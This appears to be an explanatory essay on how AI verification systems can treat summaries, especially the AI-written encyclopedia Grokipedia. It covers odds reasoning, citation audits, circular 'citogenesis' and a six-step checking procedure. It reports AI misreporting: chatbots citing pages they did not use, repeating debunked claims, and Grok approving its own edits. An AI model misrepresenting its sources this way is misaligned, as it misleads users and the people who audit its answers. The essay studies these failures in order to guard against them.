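The health website's digest of the Northmoor guideline gives five days. The digest proves that a program produced those words, and it is indirect evidence of what the guideline contains. Suppose such programs give "five" 90% of the time when the guideline contains "five", and 3% of the time when it contains another number. Reading "five" in the digest then multiplies the odds that the guideline contains "five" by 0.9 / 0.03 = 30.

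Once someone has opened the guideline and read "five" there, the digest has nothing to add. The guideline could still contain a misprint, but the digest is no help in finding out:

P(digest gives five | guideline gives five, correctly) / P(digest gives five | guideline gives five, by misprint) = 0.9 / 0.9 = 1

The program was given only the guideline, so it would write "five" equally often in both cases, a ratio of 1. A system that already has the original should therefore count the summary as no additional support, even if the summary is accurate. The ratio could differ from 1 if the model also drew on relevant information from its training, but nobody can trace that information to a source or distinguish it from a guess.

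### Hard cases

How this rule applies depends on whether the author, human or machine, observed, decided or calculated something that the cited documents don't contain.

A Wikipedia article is therefore derivative too. Wikipedia's rules forbid editors to add original research, so even an excellent article gives no support beyond its sources. Open editing and a public edit history make the article more likely to report those sources correctly. In the example above, they would raise the 30 but leave the 1 unchanged.

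A systematic review collects the studies on a question by a stated method and often combines their results. Suppose three trials treated 100 patients each and cured 60, 66 and 75. The pooled cure rate of 67% (201 of 300) appears in none of the trials, so a system can cite the review for it. But the reviewers treated no patients, so the review and its trials together provide evidence on 300 patients, not 600. A system could handle a machine-written review the same way if the review listed its studies and calculations and someone repeated the calculations.

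An official notice can be a primary source even if a language model drafted it. If Northmoor's head pharmacist approves and issues a notice that sets a five-day course, the hospital's decision makes that the rule. But a sentence in the same notice about what "recent studies show" only restates those studies, and the pharmacist may not have checked it.

A page on an organisation's official website doesn't necessarily represent its views. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents that includes the entry *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia*. Grokipedia is an AI-written encyclopedia. The entry itself carries an "AI generated" label and a warning not to report it as the OECD's official view. An allowlist that admits the OECD's website would treat this page as authoritative despite that warning.

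When an AI answer quotes a page that has since disappeared, the answer may be the only remaining evidence of the wording. In the archive.today case, a sentence that Patokallio had quoted on his blog helped to expose an altered snapshot after the original post had disappeared. But language models also invent quotations, so a verifier needs to know whether the system fetched the page. A stored copy of the fetched text would show this. Without one, a verifier can report that an AI answer attributed the words to the page, and that nobody can check them.

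An AI verifier may find another verifier's verdict among its search results. It should use the other system's list of sources and ignore the verdict. If it reads the same pages and agrees, a misreading becomes less likely, but the claim still depends on those pages. Agreement is less useful when a model checks its own work. Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI, writes Grokipedia's articles, which carry the words "Fact-checked by Grok". Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Grok was also the main source of suggested edits to the site, which it then approved itself.

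### Grokipedia

xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles, as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers politically biased. Grok writes the articles and assembles their citations, as *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) explains, while readers can only suggest corrections. Many articles cite Wikipedia at the end, as Fortune (2025) noticed in the first week.

*What did Elon change?* (2025) compared the sources cited by Grokipedia and Wikipedia. Fifty-seven websites were among the 100 most cited in both. Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but a smaller share of them came from websites rated as reliable by Wikipedia's editors and in an independent set of ratings. A long reference list is therefore a poor sign of quality when a program can extend it with almost no effort.

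It is less clear how much of Grokipedia is copied. Law (2026), in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, compared 10,000 pairs of articles on the same subjects for Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing data. The pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.79, against about 0.62 for mismatched pairs. This is weak evidence of copying, since separately written articles on the same subject would also be more similar than articles on different subjects. Some articles carry notices that their content is "adapted from Wikipedia", which is better evidence. According to Trinity College Dublin, researchers in Dublin compared nearly 18,000 pairs and found that many Grokipedia articles closely resembled Wikipedia's, while a substantial subset differed in style, sourcing and political leaning. A retrieval system therefore can't assume either way whether a given Grokipedia article is a copy.

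#### The January 2026 test

In January 2026, *The Guardian* asked GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, more than a dozen questions on subjects such as Iran's political structures and Holocaust deniers. Its answers cited Grokipedia nine times, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source multiple times*. The model did not cite Grokipedia when the newspaper prompted it to repeat misinformation about the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol or about media bias against Donald Trump, but it did on more obscure matters, including the Iranian government's alleged links to the telecoms company MTN-Irancell. It also repeated debunked claims about the historian Richard Evans, an expert witness in Holocaust denier David Irving's libel trial. Anthropic's Claude also cited Grokipedia, on petroleum production and Scottish ales.

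The pattern resembles that of the Pravda network, whose pages appeared in answers mainly where little other material existed. Nine citations in a dozen or so answers isn't an error rate, because the newspaper chose the questions, one answer can contain several citations, and a citation may support a correct statement.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's search uses a broad range of public sources, that filters reduce the risk of showing links associated with severe harm, and that citations clearly show which sources "informed a response". xAI has answered several news organisations' questions about Grokipedia with the automated message "Legacy Media Lies".

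Three outlets summarised the same newspaper article about the test but gave conflicting accounts. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that ChatGPT did not list Grokipedia as a source, whereas The Indian Express and Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* describe explicit citations. Human summaries can also depart from their source, so opening the original is more reliable than accepting the majority account.

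#### How often AI systems cited it

A few days later, The Verge published counts from Ahrefs, which beSpacific reproduces in *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. Across 13.6 million prompts, about 263,000 ChatGPT responses (1.9%) referred to Grokipedia and 2.9 million (21%) referred to the English Wikipedia. Jim Yu of the analytics firm BrightEdge said that ChatGPT often placed Grokipedia among the first sources it cited, while Google's AI Overviews typically used it to supplement several other sources.

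Profound, another marketing firm, put Grokipedia's share at only 0.01% to 0.02% of daily ChatGPT citations, according to The News International's *ChatGPT and Google Gemini increasingly cite Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. One response may cite many pages, so a share of citations tends to be lower than a share of responses, but this explains only part of the gap. Even with ten citations in every response, 1.9% of responses would mean about 0.2% of citations, roughly 10 to 20 times Profound's figure. The firms probably used different prompts, and neither figure measures what ordinary users see.

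In March 2026, Law counted 356,200 AI citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, a ratio of 1 to 70. Wikipedia had an estimated 1,615 times as many visits from search engines as Grokipedia, so Grokipedia received about 23 times as many AI citations per search visit. Its influence came mostly through AI systems, which makes it harder for readers to notice and report its errors.

Citations then seem to have fallen. Stan Ventures' *The Rise and Fall of Grokipedia* reports that mentions of Grokipedia fell by 87% in AI Overviews between 10 January and 1 April, and had stopped in ChatGPT by 28 February. These figures need independent confirmation, because Stan Ventures sells marketing services and its data include AI Overviews citations of Grokipedia dated 3 October 2025, more than three weeks before the site launched.

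Grokipedia's articles also went out of date without notice to readers. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) found no changes to article text after 24 April 2026. The site kept accepting corrections, and 13,002 suggestions from people were waiting in the queue, according to PPC Land. Until updates resumed in September, an AI system that retrieved an article had no warning that the cited pages might have changed since Grok last read them.

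#### Wikipedia's response

Wikipedia's editors deprecated Grokipedia in late 2025, which means articles should not cite it. The Chenab Times' *Wikipedia Declares ‘Grokipedia’ an Unreliable Source* (2026) gives three main reasons: language models make errors that are hard to trace to a source, text that comes from Wikipedia can't confirm Wikipedia, and xAI publishes no detailed record of changes or editorial standards. By 31 October, four days after Grokipedia launched, Wikipedia had filters running that warn editors who try to add a Grokipedia link or log the attempt.

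The objection about copied text would apply even if Grokipedia were perfectly accurate. The other two objections are about its quality, and xAI could in principle address them with better models and a public edit history.

AI companies may also be turning away from this kind of page. Southern (October 2026) reported in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* that government health, research and regulator websites had climbed ChatGPT's US citation ranking while explainer sites had fallen. This is encouraging, but a ranking of websites doesn't show whether the cited pages support the answers.

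### Three ways a citation can fail

A citation can lead to a page that doesn't exist. A program can detect many of these citations by fetching the address, but it has to distinguish an invented address from one that no longer works or that blocks automated visitors.

A citation can also lead to a real page that doesn't support the sentence citing it. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, found an example in Grokipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist. The article matched Wikipedia's except for an added claim that her father died in May 2021. The source cited for this claim dated from 2017, so it can't have reported his death. To detect this failure, someone has to read the cited page and compare it with the sentence.

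Finally, a cited page can support a sentence even though the model didn't use the page to write it. The model may have taken the statement from its training or from another page, then added a link to a page that happens to match. Readers can't see this, because the page exists and the passage supports the sentence. To detect it, a researcher has to change what the model reads and check whether the answer changes. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that up to 57% of the citations they tested didn't reflect real use of the cited document, even where the citations were correct.

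An uninformative link of this kind does less harm than the other two failures if the reader only wants to confirm the sentence, but more harm if someone later needs to correct the answer. Suppose a chatbot takes a claim from Grokipedia and cites a newspaper that agrees with it. If Grokipedia corrects the claim, a search of past answers for citations to Grokipedia will miss this one. Grokipedia itself may have the same problem. Jason Koebler of 404 Media noticed pages with the stray words "Wait, no, can't cite Wiki", which suggests that Grok sometimes read Wikipedia and then looked for something else to cite.

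OpenAI says that citations show which sources informed a response. This is a stronger claim than it seems, because it means the model used those sources. Outsiders can check whether a page supports a sentence, but they usually can't check whether the model used the page.

### What the audits found

Three large audits from 2025 measured different parts of this problem. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center gave AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Kevin Wu and colleagues built SourceCheckup, a program that splits medical answers into statements and uses a language model to check each statement against the cited pages. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists judge AI assistants' answers to questions about the news.

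| Audit | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, March 2025 | 1,600 queries to eight AI search tools | More than 60% of answers wrong |
| SourceCheckup, April 2025 | 800 medical questions, seven models, about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources | 50% to 90% of answers not fully supported, depending on the model |
| EBU and BBC, October 2025 | More than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages | 31% with serious sourcing problems, 45% with a significant problem of any kind |

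Some of the products tested in early 2025 often gave invented web addresses. In the Tow Center's audit, xAI's Grok 3 gave links that led to error pages in 154 of 200 answers. Einarsson and colleagues, who ran the Icelandic comparison of curated and web sources in 2026, regard fabricated references as a shrinking problem because later models cite more accurately, though still imperfectly.

Unsupported sentences are harder to eliminate, because a search tool can find a real page on the right subject that doesn't contain the claim. In the SourceCheckup audit, GPT-4o with web search did better than most of the other models, but the cited pages failed to support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. These figures suggest that unsupported statements are concentrated in some answers. If every answer contained five statements and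 each had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, only 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of answers would be fully supported, but more than half were. Checking one citation therefore gives a reader some evidence about the others in the same answer.

The judge in that audit was a language model that agreed with the consensus of a group of doctors 88% of the time. That agreement is high enough to show a large problem but not to rank models that differ by a few points.

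In an audit by the EBU and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged AI assistants' answers and found major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated details, in 20% of them. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of its sourcing. The prompts asked the assistants to use the participating broadcaster's material where possible, which ordinary users seldom do. The broadcasters also have an interest in how AI companies use their work. The audit covered free versions of the assistants from mid-2025, so its percentages don't describe current products.

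A correct and well-supported citation can still point to a poorly chosen source. In the Icelandic study, none of the 287 web-search answers cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. Neither this study nor the three audits tested whether the cited pages had informed the answers, so they can't show how often systems cite pages they didn't use.

### Four citations, one origin

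A claim with several citations may have only one original source. The Verge, beSpacific, The News International and Storyboard18 all report the count of 263,000 ChatGPT responses, but the last three took it from The Verge, which took it from Glen Allsopp of Ahrefs, the company that made the count.

Treating them as four confirmations makes a large difference. Suppose the figure starts with even odds of being roughly right, and one competent count multiplies those odds by 3.

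| Method | Calculation | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Count all four publications | 3⁴ = 81, so odds of 81 to 1 | 99% |
| Count the one origin | 3¹ = 3, so odds of 3 to 1 | 75% |

The factor of 3 is invented, but any factor above 1 leads to the same kind of exaggeration. Law's later figures also come from Ahrefs, so they aren't a second source. Profound's figure comes from a different source and points to a much smaller share.

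This chain at least ends with somebody who counted something. In circular support, it leads back to where it began. Consider an invented claim that Northmoor Hospital's founder was a ship's surgeon:

1. A volunteer adds the sentence to the hospital's Wikipedia article without a source.
2. An AI encyclopedia adapts the article and cites Wikipedia.
3. A chatbot repeats the claim and cites the AI encyclopedia.
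4. A newspaper reporter uses the chatbot's answer in a feature about the hospital.
5. Another volunteer notices that the Wikipedia sentence has no source and adds the newspaper feature.

A search now returns Wikipedia, the AI encyclopedia, the chatbot's published answer and the newspaper, each with some support. All four trace back to the first volunteer's sentence. The claim rests on one observation if that volunteer had read an old plaque, or on none if the volunteer guessed.

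The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this process "citogenesis" in 2011. AI summaries speed it up and add steps that leave no public record. Wikipedia's rule against citing Grokipedia keeps a claim from returning to an article directly, but the claim can still return if a newspaper repeats it and an editor cites the newspaper.

A program can look for circular citations by following each page's citations and listing the pages it has visited. If the trail reaches a person who saw, decided or measured something, the program counts one origin. If it returns to a page already on the list, that path has no origin. Comparing dates also helps. Wikipedia's edit history would show that the sentence about the surgeon was older than the newspaper feature that now supports it. That is a good reason to ask whether the reporter took the claim from Wikipedia, though it isn't proof, since the reporter might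 have checked the hospital's records.

### A procedure for handling summaries

A system doesn't have to discard summaries, which are often the quickest way to find good sources. It can handle them in six steps:

1. **Label the summary.** Record in the derivation field that the text restates other documents, and keep the label with every passage cut from it.
2. **Use it to find sources.** Collect its links, and also any names, dates and titles that could serve as search terms.
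3. **Open the cited page.** Save its text and the time of retrieval, and make sure that it isn't an error page or a login screen.
4. **Check the passage.** Find the sentences that bear on the claim and compare the details, especially numbers, dates, negations and qualifications such as "in mice".
5. **Cite that page.** If it turns out to be another summary, repeat the steps with its sources.
6. **Count the summary as zero further support.** It may stay in the record as the way the system found the page.

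For example, when a chatbot answer cites Grokipedia on Richard Evans's role in the Irving trial, the system labels both the answer and the Grokipedia article as summaries and uses them to learn the name and date of the case. It then opens the judgment, which the court published in April 2000, and looks for the judge's remarks on Evans's evidence. The system follows the judgment if it contradicts the article, and cites only the judgment if the two agree.

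Checking the passage works best as a separate step in which the model sees only the claim and the page's text. A model that also sees the summary may read the summary's interpretation into the page. None of the audits above compared the two arrangements, so this is a precaution whose benefit is unproven.

Some summaries include no sources that a verification system can open. Southern reports that most ChatGPT answers to free users who weren't logged in involved no web search. The verification system can still search for the claim, but if it finds no other source, it should treat the claim as unsupported, even if the answer sounds confident.

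### Objections

Following every link takes time and money. If an answer makes eight statements with two links each, a full check means opening 16 pages. But a verdict often depends on only one or two statements, which would take at most four pages to check. The system can also save each result and reuse it for other users until the page changes. A developer may reasonably skip the check for a question about a singer's discography and tell the reader that the answer relies on a summary, but the possible harm from a wrong drug dose justifies opening four pages.

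Many good sources are behind paywalls or block automated access, while summaries of them are free. A strict rule could therefore lead a system to use whatever sources are open, which may be worse. The system should first look for a legal open copy, such as an author's manuscript, or an abstract that contains the claim. If it finds neither, it can report what the summary attributes to the study and state that it hasn't seen the study itself. This is less satisfactory than a direct citation, but a reader with library access can check the study.

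A summary can also be more accurate than a weak original. Reuters Institute's *Grok's responses to questions on the German elections were mostly accurate* describes answers that were probably better than many individual posts about the election. But their quality depended on the professional journalists and public broadcasters whose work the chatbots used. A summary that corrects a careless blog usually draws on a better page, which the system can cite. Sometimes the model contributes something of its own, for instance by noticing that a table's rows don't add up to its total. The system can present this as a calculation that readers can check.

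The last objection is that nobody can reliably tell machine-written text from human writing. Detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human writing. In a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, seven detectors flagged more than half of the English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. A rule that penalised AI text would therefore be unfair and easy to evade.

The procedure mostly avoids this problem because it depends on what a text adds rather than who wrote it. A reporter's rewrite of a press release and a chatbot's rewrite both add no further support. Labels such as the OECD's save work where they exist, but the system can also recognise a restatement by its links and lack of first-hand detail. It will still make mistakes, because a program can invent interviews and site visits to make a summary look like original reporting, and some honest witnesses write as if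 they were summarising someone else. When the origin of a decisive claim remains unclear, the system should look for the people or records the text mentions, and leave the claim unconfirmed if it can't find them.
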